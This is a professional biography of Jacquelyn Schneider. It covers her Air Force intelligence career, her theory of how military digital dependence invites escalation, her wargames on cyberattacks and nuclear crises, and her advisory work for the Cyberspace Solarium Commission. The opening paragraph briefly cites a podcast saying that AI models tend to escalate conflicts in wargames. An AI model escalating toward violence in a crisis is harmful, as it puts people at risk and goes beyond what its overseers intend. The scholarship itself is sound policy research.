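# Jacquelyn Schneider: a professional biography

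## Air Force intelligence and doctoral research on cyber conflict

Jacquelyn Schneider is an American political scientist who studies how people make decisions about new technology in international crises. Before she became a scholar, she spent six years as a US Air Force intelligence officer. According to her Hoover Institution biography, she is the Hargrove Hoover Fellow at the institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University, and directs its Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. Much of her work builds on a result she did not expect, that people who play out a crisis in her games seldom answer a cyberattack with violence. She also works on artificial intelligence in war. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), a podcast episode for Air Force personnel, discusses why AI models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

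### Wargames, escalation and deterrence

Schneider, Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT and Reid Pauly of Brown University defined a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules that limit what players can do, and consequences for their decisions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider said she follows this definition when she designs games but relaxes it when she collects old ones for Hoover's archive, because many historical games would not meet it. For the archive, an exercise needs only some element of chance, a scenario or a game inside it.

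Schneider explained in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that in her own games, groups of four to six people take roles such as head of state or finance minister and argue over a crisis as a National Security Council would. Each group writes a plan stating what it will do and why, the means it will use, and the risks. Players then individually answer a survey about why they made their choices and whether a different capability would have changed how they played.

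She looks mostly for escalation in these plans, meaning a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Escalation can come in small steps. In two games about Vietnam in 1964, Sigma I and Sigma II, senior officials of the Johnson administration answered each enemy move with something slightly more violent, and the tactic did little to defeat the Viet Cong.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail or bring unacceptable consequences. The attacker has to believe the threat, and Schneider doubts that threats of cyberattack are believable enough. In another Hoover interview, she told Jonathan Movroydis that people do not find cyber threats credible and react to them with little emotion, partly because the damage tends to be slow and indirect. An air strike, by contrast, has immediate, visible results.

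### From Columbia to Cyber Command

Schneider studied economics and political science at Columbia University. Her parents had told her to find a way to pay the tuition, and the only scholarships she knew of that covered a whole Ivy League education came from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students as military officers. She joined Air Force ROTC, then served six years on active duty in South Korea and Japan.

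Most of the job was gathering intelligence for US forces in Northeast Asia. In South Korea she supported the pilots of the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. She also presented political and economic analysis to senior Air Force officials. They used it to decide on targets and to plan what the service then called effects-based operations, which combine military and non-military means. She did some technical work on particular weapons as well.

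She left active duty for a doctorate at George Washington University, where she mainly studied why states go to war. She also holds a master's degree from Arizona State University, and The Cipher Brief says both degrees are in political science. Her doctoral work led her to ask how a conflict in computer networks might grow into a full-scale war. She told The Record that many people feared this in the early 2010s, because a victim might not know who had attacked it and offensive cyber operations (actions through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems) looked quick and fairly easy.

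During graduate school, Schneider also worked on deterrence and stability in cyberspace as an Air Force reservist in the strategy and plans office of US Cyber Command. The Defense Department had created the command in 2010 after a serious cyberattack on its own systems, and Schneider recalled that many people questioned its purpose in those early years. She was still a reservist there in May 2018, according to a biography from the consultancy NSI. Her reserve assignment has since changed to US Space Systems Command, which develops and buys equipment for the Space Force.

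During her studies she also began working with Washington think tanks. In August 2016, while she was still a doctoral candidate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first full statement of her best-known argument. She became an assistant professor at the Naval War College the same year. By May 2018 she held an adjunct position at CNAS and had left one at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Air Force.

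Schneider completed her doctorate in 2017. The American Political Science Association's *2017 Dissertation List* (2018) includes her dissertation among those completed that year, and Caitlin Talmadge (2018), a political scientist on her doctoral committee, gives the same year in her curriculum vitae. Talmadge was then studying whether a conventional war with the United States might push China to use nuclear weapons. Schneider studied a closely related question, with computer networks as the source of danger.

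### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Schneider's dissertation, *The Information Revolution and International Stability*, consists of three articles on whether digital technology has made states more likely to escalate a crisis to war, on purpose or by accident. The first sets out the capability/vulnerability paradox, in which the digital technology that makes a military stronger also gives its enemies a target and a reason to strike early. In the CNAS report *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, Schneider (2016) traced the idea to a conference on cross-domain deterrence, the use of threats in one area of warfare to prevent attacks in another.

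1. Digital networks make a military far more effective. They carry targets, images and orders almost at once, over great distances.
2. The military comes to plan its campaigns around those networks and lets its older methods lapse, until it can no longer fight well without them.
3. Attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, so each new connection adds a target without adding an equal ability to defend it.
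4. A weaker opponent, which would lose a straightforward fight, has reason to hit the networks early, with a cyber operation or with ordinary weapons.
5. The stronger state knows this. It has reason to destroy the opponent's weapons first, while its own networks still work.

In a crisis, both sides therefore gain by moving first, even the side that would win if nobody attacked its networks. When the rivals have nuclear weapons, this is a failure of strategic stability, the specialists' term for a condition in which neither side has much incentive to strike first.

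Schneider argued that the danger grows as militaries become more dependent on digital technology. She placed Cuba and Zimbabwe near the low end of the scale, with militaries that used little digital technology, fought less effectively and offered few useful cyber targets. Most states, including Japan, South Korea, Iran and Brazil, used networks but could operate without them. The United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving towards real dependence, although few if any states had reached it. She thought the most stable arrangement was a military with moderate capability and low vulnerability. Any general would prefer high capability with low vulnerability, but she judged that impossible with the technology of 2016.

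Her worked example is the radar that guides a surface-to-air missile. An analog set is hard to read, requires long training and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. A digital upgrade gives the operator a clear display, accepts targets from other sensors and counters jamming automatically. The SA-3 missile's advertised probability of destroying a target rises from 0.5 with the analog system to between 0.72 and 0.99 with the digital one. But the upgrade also lets attackers get in through the link to headquarters, the software, and hardware that often comes from outside suppliers. Crews who learned on the automated display may also lose the skill to notice a deception and override it.

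In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace and the air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that Israel had used a cyberattack to switch off the upgraded systems just beforehand. If the reports are right, the weakness in the radar example is real and an enemy can exploit it. They give less support to the further claim that such a weakness tempts states into wars they would otherwise avoid.

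Schneider saw the same pattern in the most expensive American programmes. The F-35 fighter draws much of its value from sharing data with other aircraft and with distant processing centres. Its maintenance system also needs a network, and a team of US Navy testers broke into that system without anyone noticing. The CNAS report warns that such an intrusion could ground a fleet of F-35s if there were no manual backup. Another example, close to Schneider's earlier work in Air Force intelligence, is the service's intelligence network, the Distributed Common Ground System. It lets analysts process reconnaissance data almost as it arrives. If an enemy cut the links, aircraft would have to land and upload their data through ports not built for the volume.

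She relied on history, chiefly that of oil, to argue that this weakness could lead to war. The combustion engine gave armies tanks and aircraft but made them dependent on fuel. The threat that an American embargo would immobilise its navy weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The case shows that dependence can push a state to strike first. It fits the stronger state in her argument less well, because Japan was the weaker power and the embargo had already begun, whereas a digitally dependent military would have to act on the fear of an attack that might never come.

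Every new weapon creates some weakness that opponents look for, and Schneider granted that the paradox is probably not unique to digital technology. But she gave reasons to think it is worse there. Defence lags behind attack, and cyber operations are fast and remote on a scale that physical weapons cannot match. Digital technology is also more like a railway system than a rifle, because so many weapons run on it at once that one weakness can spread through a whole force. Her argument depends a good deal on defence lagging behind attack, and she acknowledged that innovation might one day remove the attacker's advantage.

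To make forces more resilient, she wanted weapons with manual as well as digital modes, crews who train with the data links off, and campaign plans that survive the loss of a network. These measures cost money and somewhat reduce fighting power. She noted that government auditors had criticised the floppy disks in the US nuclear command system as nearly obsolete, but that the old equipment was also harder to attack through a network.

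### Offensive doctrine and six years of wargames

The second article partly explains why a military would keep choosing dependence despite the risks. It examines the balance between offence and defence in US military doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, since the information revolution began. Schneider found that offensively minded doctrine writers had invested in technologies that suited attack, and that these investments made further offensive choices more likely. Political scientists call this path dependence, where early decisions make later ones in the same direction easier. A force that has spent two decades buying for attack will therefore find it harder to invest in resilience, whatever its merits.

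For the third article, Schneider analysed six years of crisis wargames to learn how American decision-makers see cyber operations and escalation. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes these as six strategic games held at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Each involved 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve the crisis. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players changed from game to game, and the design of the cyber capabilities grew more complex as real capabilities did.

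The players' caution hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack, which some feared could "lead to nuclear war". The enemy carried out large cyberattacks, some with effects in allied countries as grave as those of a nuclear weapon, but no American team retaliated for them, even though the organisers told the players who was responsible. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

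Schneider offered several explanations for this restraint but did not claim that the games could show which was right. Americans may hold back because their country is unusually exposed to cyberattack and has overwhelming conventional force to use instead. Or they may have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber operations, encouraged by talk of "strategic" cyber weapons and by Cyber Command's origins under Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Neither idea explains very well why players did not respond to an attack. Schneider suggested that the reason may be emotional, because a virtual attack may not set off the fight-or-flight reaction that a physical threat does. If so, people in other countries should show the same restraint.

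The sixth game went differently. The leader of the American team took large risks, used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, and followed them with a major conventional offensive. Schneider concluded that a leader's personality and appetite for risk matter a great deal. There is little data, however. Up to 200 people took part in each game, but teams made the decisions, so one bold leader changed the result in a sixth of the sample.

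### Does restraint refute the paradox?

The most serious objection to the paradox is that cyber conflict has so far been rather calm. Researchers who study rival states have found that cyber operations between them do not correlate with escalation into crises or war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, answers that rivals can be in dispute for years without a crisis, so their everyday behaviour does not show what a cyber operation would do during one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) takes a middle position, arguing that cyber capabilities can calm or escalate a conflict depending on geopolitical conditions.

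The distinction between disputes and crises helps Schneider's argument because her paradox is about crises, but it doesn't answer the challenge from her own third article, in which players in a crisis still held back. The two findings are barely compatible. The paradox predicts early attacks, by any means, on military networks and on the weapons that threaten them, so a strong state that opened with air strikes on enemy launchers would fit it without using cyber operations. The games also recorded the choices of American teams, so they provide little evidence about the weaker state, whose temptation to strike is the first step in the argument.

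Schneider states the claim conditionally in the published version of the first article. Instability depends on how far a military relies on its new capabilities and on whether adversaries can exploit the weaknesses, and the result is "potential pockets of dangerous instability" rather than a general slide towards war. More centralised networks and heavier dependence on data would increase the danger. This version of the paradox is consistent with a long record of cyber restraint, but it is harder to test, since a quiet decade may only mean that the conditions were absent. Testing it required evidence from crises in which players faced a known weakness in systems they could not do without. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) later looked for such evidence in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a cyber and nuclear wargame with 580 players.

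## Naval War College: wargames on cyberattack and nuclear crisis

In 2016 Schneider became an assistant professor in the Strategic and Operational Research Department of the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. She also joined the core faculty of its Center for Cyber Conflict Studies, which used money from the college's foundation to run unclassified games and other events on cyber conflict. Benjamin Schechter, a research associate at the centre, and Rachael Shaffer, a research assistant in her department, worked with her on most of the games that followed.

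By November 2018 the department had a new Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute. It seems to have taken over the centre's work, since U.S. Naval War College (2019) credits the institute with a series of infrastructure games, including the one Schneider directed in 2017. She later became a non-resident fellow there. She was still teaching at the college at the end of July 2019 and was running games at Hoover as a fellow by March 2020, so she left between those dates.

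### The 2017 infrastructure game

The officials in Schneider's dissertation games had not retaliated even for very destructive cyberattacks, and real governments had behaved similarly. An Iranian attack wiped more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, but no military crisis followed. Schneider wanted to know whether a cyberattack could ever do enough damage to provoke retaliation, so she decided to ask the likely victims. In the United States, private companies own most critical infrastructure, systems such as power, water, finance and transport whose failure would gravely harm the country.

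In July 2017, about 125 people came to Newport for a two-day game directed by Schneider. They included New York police and fire officials, staff from federal agencies, and executives from Boeing, Citi, JetBlue and Tyson. Schneider asked them when an attack on infrastructure becomes a national security incident, and when and in what role the Defense Department should get involved. US policy treated a national security incident as the threshold for federal action but never clearly defined it. In *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer expected the answers to depend on the effect of the attack, the sector it hit, and whether the attacker was a state.

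Players faced 33 attacks across 14 sectors each day. On the first day, the attacker was a state without nuclear weapons that an embargo had cut off from oil. It hoped to weaken a stronger military by hitting the civilian systems that supported it. On the second day, the attacker was an extremist group that wanted to make money and spread terror. The effects ranged from lost data to physical damage, deaths and nuclear fallout. The designers left out combinations that players would have found absurd, so attacks killed people in only five sectors. Companies, local and state governments, and federal agencies played in separate groups. They filled in a form for every action or request and a survey at the end of each day.

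The companies mostly handled the attacks themselves. Internal measures and public statements made up 67% of the actions that companies and local and state governments took. Another 16% were requests for emergency help and 1% were requests for retaliation. Nobody asked the government to defend a company's network. When the players representing the FBI and the Justice Department sent out a patch against ransomware, the companies objected that the government did not know their systems well enough. In *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, published in War on the Rocks, Schneider gave a first count of almost 50 requests for government aid. Seven went to the Defense Department, four for information and three for retaliation after attacks on the electric and nuclear sectors. In the closing discussions, however, players wanted the military to do more to degrade the enemy's ability to attack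 beforehand, and to punish states that attacked anyway.

When the survey asked what made an attack a national security incident, 46% of respondents on the first day and 50% on the second chose the size of its effect. On the same days, 23% and 30% chose the target, and 23% and 11% chose the attacker's identity. Attacks closed the banks and stock markets on both days, but only 7% to 8% of respondents thought the finance sector had suffered a national security incident. Players said any death would make an attack a national security incident, but their actions changed significantly only after the two attacks, out of 66, that had nuclear effects.

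Players cared more about how far the damage spread than about how many people died at the start. Attacks on the energy sector killed four people each day, while attacks on chemical plants killed six on the first day and four on the second. Players still ranked energy well above chemicals as a national security concern, because other industries could not work without power. In the transport sector, twelve people died on the second day, but players mainly cited the decision to ground every flight.

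Schneider and colleagues recommended that the government state openly which attacks it would punish, and limit that promise to a few sectors, perhaps energy, transport, nuclear, water and communications, rather than the 16 covered by official policy. "If everything matters, then adversaries may believe that nothing matters," they wrote. The survey supports shortening the list more strongly than it supports these five choices. The list omitted chemicals, which ranked among the leading sectors on both days, and included water and communications because other sectors depend on them. The team also advised companies to share information across industries as well as within them, and states to consider moving National Guard resources into cyber defence. It urged the Navy, which has no National Guard, to build ties with the Guard units that would help restore the civilian networks its bases use.

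The team acknowledged the game's limits. A few executives could not speak for a whole industry, and players at an event billed as a cyber game were bound to concentrate on cyberattacks. The organisers also told everyone who the attacker was, which kept the game unclassified and focused on effects but removed the doubt that surrounds most real cyberattacks. On the second day, the players' tools changed along with the attacker, because their network was degraded and they worked without the gaming software. The finding that players acted much the same whether or not they faced a state is therefore shaky.

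### Defend Forward in 2019

In 2018 the Defense Department adopted Defend Forward, a policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. Schneider co-wrote a game to find out how the policy would work for the banks and power companies it affected. She told the U.S. Naval War College that the concept was written for everyday competition and that the game would show how it applied in a crisis.

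More than 100 people took part in the July 2019 wargame, about half of them senior figures from finance and energy. They ran eight fictional companies in Blue State, while other players represented its government and a rival, Red State. Red probed Blue's banks and utilities for six months of game time, then tried to sway an election in Green State, Blue's ally. The organisers mixed in attacks by criminals and other groups, so players often could not tell who was responsible.

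Blue's government disrupted Red's hackers and also attacked Red's finance and energy systems, so that each side could hurt the other. According to the Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute's *Defend Forward*, the executives worried about how this would affect global markets and consumer confidence. They were happy for the military to damage an enemy's ability to hack, but had no clear way to ask for it. The institute recommended that the department concentrate on such operations and distinguish them, in public and internally, from threats against another country's infrastructure. It described its findings as "suggestive not definitive".

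Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer who took part, criticised the game's realism in Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality* (2019). Very few of the electricity players were engineers or plant operators. After finding malware that had caused no outage, the utilities cut all their outside connections, including payroll and links to the energy market. Blue's military struck Red in response, although the malware was not Red's. Weiss noted that real utilities had reacted very differently when they found malware on their networks.

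The mistake about the culprit is arguably a useful result, since the organisers had added the other attacks to make attribution hard. The shortage of engineers is a more serious flaw, because someone who knew the grid might have calmed everyone down. Blue's readiness to attack contrasts with the restraint in Schneider's other games, but a game named after an offensive policy probably encourages players to try it. Another participant wrote in ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security* that Blue's counterstrike startled Red into sparing civilian targets, though it also shook the financial markets.

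### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider's largest project at the college concerned nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and networks through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation programme that set aside more than $77 billion to replace analog NC3 equipment with digital systems. Most scholars who had written on the subject thought that weaknesses in such systems would tempt a frightened government to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, as the capability/vulnerability paradox also suggests.

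The game series began in Bangkok in May 2018, with 18 players at an unofficial meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts. It continued in Norway, Argentina, Sandia National Laboratories and several American universities, and ended online in May 2020. A total of 580 people played in 115 teams. Slightly more than half had played by the end of August 2019, so the series spans Schneider's move to Hoover. The papers came out after she moved.

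Every team governed Our State, which had the same strength as its neighbour, Other State. Both had nuclear weapons. In the milder of two crises, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the more severe one, it invaded Our State, readied its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and explained their plans. The game took about three hours.

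Only the cyber handouts differed. Some teams learned that they had an exploit against Other State's NC3, with "a high probability of success", that would prevent it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some teams learned, in almost the same words, that Other State had such an exploit against their own NC3. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to both conditions, one or neither. They deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful so that if players still ignored it, the reason could not be that it was too weak.

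Nobody used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one 85% of teams launched air attacks and 81% put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons. The differences between conditions were large:

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, severe crisis | Nuclear weapons used, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit, no vulnerability | 41% | 82% | 21% |
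| Has an exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Has a vulnerability, no exploit | 28% | just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |
| Has neither | 28% | (see above) | 0% |

Around 97 teams played the severe crisis. If the conditions were roughly equal in size, 21% is about five teams and 11% is two or three, so the gap between those two rows means little. Teams with an exploit launched roughly eight nuclear attacks and teams without one launched none, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

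### Confidence and fear

Teams with a vulnerability in their own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and no exploit against their opponent's had the most reason to be frightened, but they were the most careful. Among their players, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team wrote in its plan that it was using nuclear weapons because it feared for its NC3.

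Having an exploit emboldened players. The most common reason they gave for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many also thought a covert cyberattack was less escalatory than the alternatives. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, an effort to disable the enemy's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and four planned a campaign without it. A player who believes the enemy cannot launch for a few hours has a reason to attack during those hours, but the enemy may not believe that an attack on its missiles has a limited aim.

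This is why Schneider concludes that false confidence drives escalation more than fear does. The evidence that players were confident is strong, but it is less clear that their confidence was false. According to the handout, the exploit would probably work, so a team that believed this was only following its briefing. Better evidence is that just over 30% of the teams told they had no access to Other State's NC3 planned to attack it anyway in the severe crisis, and many built their whole plan around doing so. Players also treated the same wording differently depending on whose network was at risk. They trusted the exploit, but some vulnerable teams planned to patch a flaw even though the organisers had told them that they did not know where it was or how to fix it.

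Fear did, however, lead some vulnerable teams to give junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to hand the decision to an automatic system, so that an enemy could not paralyse them by cutting off their leaders. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyberattack on its NC3. Such measures remove the pressure to strike first but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Schneider and colleagues count this as misplaced confidence too, because players who doubted the network trusted a machine or a distant officer instead.

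The results support one half of the paradox better than the other. A weakness in an enemy's network tempted players to attack it and to use conventional weapons as well. A weakness in their own network did not make them use nuclear weapons first, although some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability said they attacked Other State's NC3 because they assumed their own was compromised. In the milder crisis, however, teams with both used the exploit only about half as often as teams with only an exploit. This looks like deterrence, but the effect had disappeared by the severe crisis.

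Schneider and colleagues recommended NC3 networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, because an attacker who doubts that an exploit will work is more likely to hold back. They acknowledged that an exploit as powerful as the one in the game is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised network with very few backups. Schneider (2026) has since centred her argument on network structure, arguing that highly centralised nodes make a network efficient but can give an enemy reason to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk of unintended escalation.

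Most cyber operations in the series did not involve nuclear weapons, and these mattered much less than those that did. In *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022) asked whether players used cyber operations to replace other tools, to support them, or to do something new. Before war broke out, players mostly used cyber operations alongside diplomacy to shape the story told about the crisis. Once the fighting had escalated, players used them to support military operations. Cyber operations had little influence on how violent the crisis became in either case.

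Other researchers' evidence supports the finding of restraint, but not all of the details. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes separate games in which players tended to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) draws on 11 years of real military campaigns and concludes that states mostly use cyber and conventional operations independently, partly because coordinating them is hard. Schneider's players assumed they could coordinate the two, and the game did not test that assumption.

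### Would real leaders do the same?

Schneider and colleagues gave the teams in these games no opponent and did not judge the results of their moves, so that they could compare teams fairly. The severe crisis began the same way whatever a team had done before. This design is hard to reconcile with Schneider's own definition of a wargame, which requires consequences. The lack of consequences matters most for the finding about confidence, because a team whose cyberattack failed would have learned from it. The researchers replied that players thought ahead anyway, writing plans such as "if they do this, we will do that" and saving exploits for later.

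Another limitation is that teams made decisions as a group. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". A US president can order a nuclear strike without the cabinet's consent, so the 9% figure may partly reflect groups restraining individual players, and it is not an estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. The comparison between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable, because both played under the same artificial rules.

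Schneider answers doubts about generalising from wargames mainly by repeating them. She told the Hoover Institution that most Defense Department games run once, or once a year, whereas she repeats a game with different groups until she can tell a lasting pattern from one day's result. She has also compared experts with non-experts. She told The Record that cyber specialists use cyber tools with more nuance but respond to a crisis much as nuclear specialists do. In her experience, expertise matters more in technical games than in strategic ones, and undergraduates play a lot like senior officials.

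That is a good answer to the criticism that she asked the wrong people, but it does not show that senior officials would behave in a real crisis as they do in a three-hour game. Schneider herself raises a harder problem, the players' nationality. American players nearly always open cautiously, gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some of her foreign audiences are more aggressive. Officers in South America were more willing than NATO players to attack nuclear forces early, perhaps because they had not spent decades hearing about nuclear stability. In the nuclear series, 71% of the players were American. The others came from more than 30 countries, including India and Pakistan, but not Russia or China.

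## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission and US cyber strategy

While the nuclear wargames were still running, Schneider advised the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to write a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Her games had raised a problem relevant to this work, because early US cyber strategies relied heavily on deterrence. If people seldom respond to a cyberattack with force, an attacker has little reason to fear it.

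### How the commission worked

Congress created the commission in the defence act for fiscal 2019. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, chaired it. Its 14 commissioners were four members of Congress, four executive branch officials and six people from the private sector, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

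The commission took its name from Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies against the Soviet Union. The commission also set up three task forces. One argued for disrupting and punishing attackers, another for stronger defences, and the third for international norms that encourage restraint. Staff and commissioners held more than 300 interviews over five months, and outside critics looked for weaknesses in each strategy. In October 2019 the task forces defended their ideas at Fort McNair in Washington, where they had to explain how they would handle widespread cyberattacks on a fictional country and its allies.

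The commissioners did not pick a winner. In its March 2020 report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) combined all three approaches under the name "layered cyber deterrence". The idea is to raise the costs and reduce the benefits that an attacker expects:

1. Shape behaviour: the United States and its allies agree on what is unacceptable in cyberspace and enforce it through diplomacy, sanctions and prosecutions.
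2. Deny benefits: government and companies make networks harder to break into and quicker to restore, and plan how to restart the economy after a major attack.
3. Impose costs: the United States keeps the means to retaliate, military and otherwise, and tells rivals what they risk by attacking.

The commission emphasised the second layer most. It thought none of the three would work unless the government was reorganised, and it wanted Defend Forward to be part of all of them. The Defense Department had written Defend Forward as a military policy, and the commission widened it to include tools such as sanctions and law enforcement. The report contained "more than 75" recommendations by its own count, or 82 according to later assessments. The staff turned 54 of them into draft legislation to make them easier to pass.

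The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Staff* page lists Schneider as "Senior Advisor", although her biographies say "senior policy advisor". She was not a commissioner and did not head a task force. Two of the commission's recommendations are close to her research. One was to hold a national cyber exercise every two years, and the other was to assess cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The commission issued its recommendations as a body, so they are not evidence of what she personally proposed.

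### Schneider's plan for the Defense Department

Her own views are clearer in *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020), an essay she wrote for the national security site Lawfare. She thought the Defense Department was pursuing aims that seemed to conflict. It wanted to disrupt hackers every day without provoking escalation, to threaten punishment for the worst cyberattacks while carrying out cyber operations of its own, and to build norms of stability while staying in constant contact with its adversaries' networks.

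She proposed separating the department's work into five lines of effort, each with its own purpose and place on the scale from peacetime to nuclear war.

| Line of effort | When it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and defence | At every level, up to nuclear war | Keep military networks and weapons usable under attack |
| Defend Forward | Everyday competition | Weaken the people, tools and networks behind cyber operations against the United States |
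| Crisis response | After a major cyberattack | Restore networks and help civilians, with the National Guard leading at home |
| Support for conventional campaigns | Declared armed conflict | Attack enemy forces and their command systems |
| Strategic deterrence | Throughout, but only for the gravest attacks | Prevent cyberattacks that would cause large-scale, immediate violence or threaten the nuclear arsenal |

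The plan depends on keeping two of these lines narrow. Defend Forward should target only those who conduct cyber operations, and should do no more than disrupt their systems or destroy data. Deterrence should cover only the most violent attacks, because the United States can credibly threaten to answer those with conventional or nuclear weapons. That fits Schneider's doubts about cyber threats, since the punishment would not have to be a cyberattack. It also fits her advice after the 2017 infrastructure game that the government promise retaliation for only a short list of attacks. Deterrence would therefore not cover many harmful attacks. If hackers closed the banks for a week and nobody died, the country would mostly have to absorb the damage and recover.

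The limit on Defend Forward is harder to keep. The United States may intend a narrow operation, but the target sees only an intrusion. Lonergan and Montgomery (2020), two senior members of the commission's staff, acknowledged in *Defend Forward as a Whole-of-Nation Effort* that the intent behind a cyber operation can be hard to discern. Players in the 2019 Defend Forward game also exceeded this limit by attacking the rival's banks and power companies as well as its hackers. The essay is weakest on norms because it doesn't explain why rivals would accept rules of restraint from a country that is regularly inside their networks.

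### Deterrence and Defend Forward

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University who had served the commission as a contributing expert, made some of the sharpest criticisms of it. In *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?*, Rovner (2020) objected that the commission had combined deterrence with a policy designed to make up for deterrence's weakness. US Cyber Command's approach, "persistent engagement", is to operate against adversaries continuously instead of waiting for a serious attack. Supporters of this approach explicitly reject deterrence, but the commission endorsed these operations, which fall under Defend Forward, as part of a deterrence strategy.

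Rovner pointed out that most hostile activity in cyberspace is crime, propaganda or spying, which deterrence theory was never meant to explain. People also tolerate cyberattacks fairly well, so he thought cyberspace was a poor place for coercion. But he thought threats could prevent damaging attacks on critical infrastructure, and he worried that the government would weaken the idea of deterrence where it was most useful by applying it to everything.

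The commission's answer was its layered strategy. Forward operations make it harder for attackers to succeed, which is deterrence by denial, while the threat of punishment matters more as military conflict approaches. Lonergan and Montgomery had also argued that Defend Forward was defensive in purpose even when individual operations were offensive. They wanted the United States to take credit for more of its operations and explain them through public diplomacy and private channels such as hotlines. An operation against a state that had broken a norm could then help establish that norm. Rovner was not persuaded, because the third layer covers everyday competition, deterrence and war all at once.

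Part of this dispute is about definitions. If Cyber Command wrecks a hacking group's servers, a supporter of persistent engagement can immediately count that as a success. It counts as deterrence only if the group decides that another attempt isn't worth the trouble, and outsiders can rarely tell why an attack did not happen. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission acknowledged this difficulty and wrote that deterrence is more likely to work against specific adversaries or kinds of behaviour than against cyber activity in general, which is close to Rovner's point.

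Most of the critic's objection does not apply to Schneider's version, because she limits deterrence to the most violent attacks and gives Defend Forward a separate purpose. The commission also wanted to deter election interference and the large-scale theft of intellectual property. On this question, her essay is closer to the critic's position than to that of the report she had advised on.

She and Rovner disagreed more plainly about the decision to merge the strategies. The 1953 teams had to submit a budget with every proposal, on the assumption that Eisenhower could not afford them all. Rovner complained that the new commission had produced a wish list and that it was unclear what, if anything, it rejected. Schneider thought the real intellectual work was making the approaches fit together. Her essay shows that this can be done on paper, but she did not say which of the five lines should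 get money and people first if the department could not fund them all.

### *Ten Years In* and a pledge of restraint

The same year, Schneider co-edited *Ten Years In*, a book on how the military was carrying out its new cyber strategy. The Naval War College's cyber institute produced it with Cyber Command, where she had worked as a reservist. In the preface, Schneider, Goldman and Warner (2020) explained why the command had changed course. In its first years, it took as little cyber action as it could and left most of the work to network defence and law enforcement. Iranian hackers then disrupted financial networks in New York, North Korea attacked Sony Pictures, and Russia tried to influence the 2016 election. They concluded that deterrence was not stopping attacks below the level of armed conflict, and that adversaries had learned how much they could do without provoking a military response.

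Cyber Command therefore changed from a "response force", held back for a major attack, to a "persistence force" that is always active. Most of the book is about what this requires in practice, such as working with private companies and measuring whether cyber units are ready. Schneider's chapter covers the recruitment of cyber talent, and Rovner's covers cyber operations in war.

The editors make a strong case against the old approach for the kinds of attack they list, but this doesn't show that persistent engagement works better. The book is not an independent test of that policy, because General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, wrote the foreword and introduction, and several other contributors were officers carrying out the policy. Schneider and colleagues called the book an "informal but informed progress report".

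In a 2020 article in The Washington Quarterly, Schneider also argued that the United States should pledge not to be the first to use strategic cyberattacks. If "strategic" means what it did in her Lawfare essay, the pledge would rule out a first cyberattack that targeted an enemy's nuclear systems or caused mass violence. Defend Forward could continue within the limits she had set for it.

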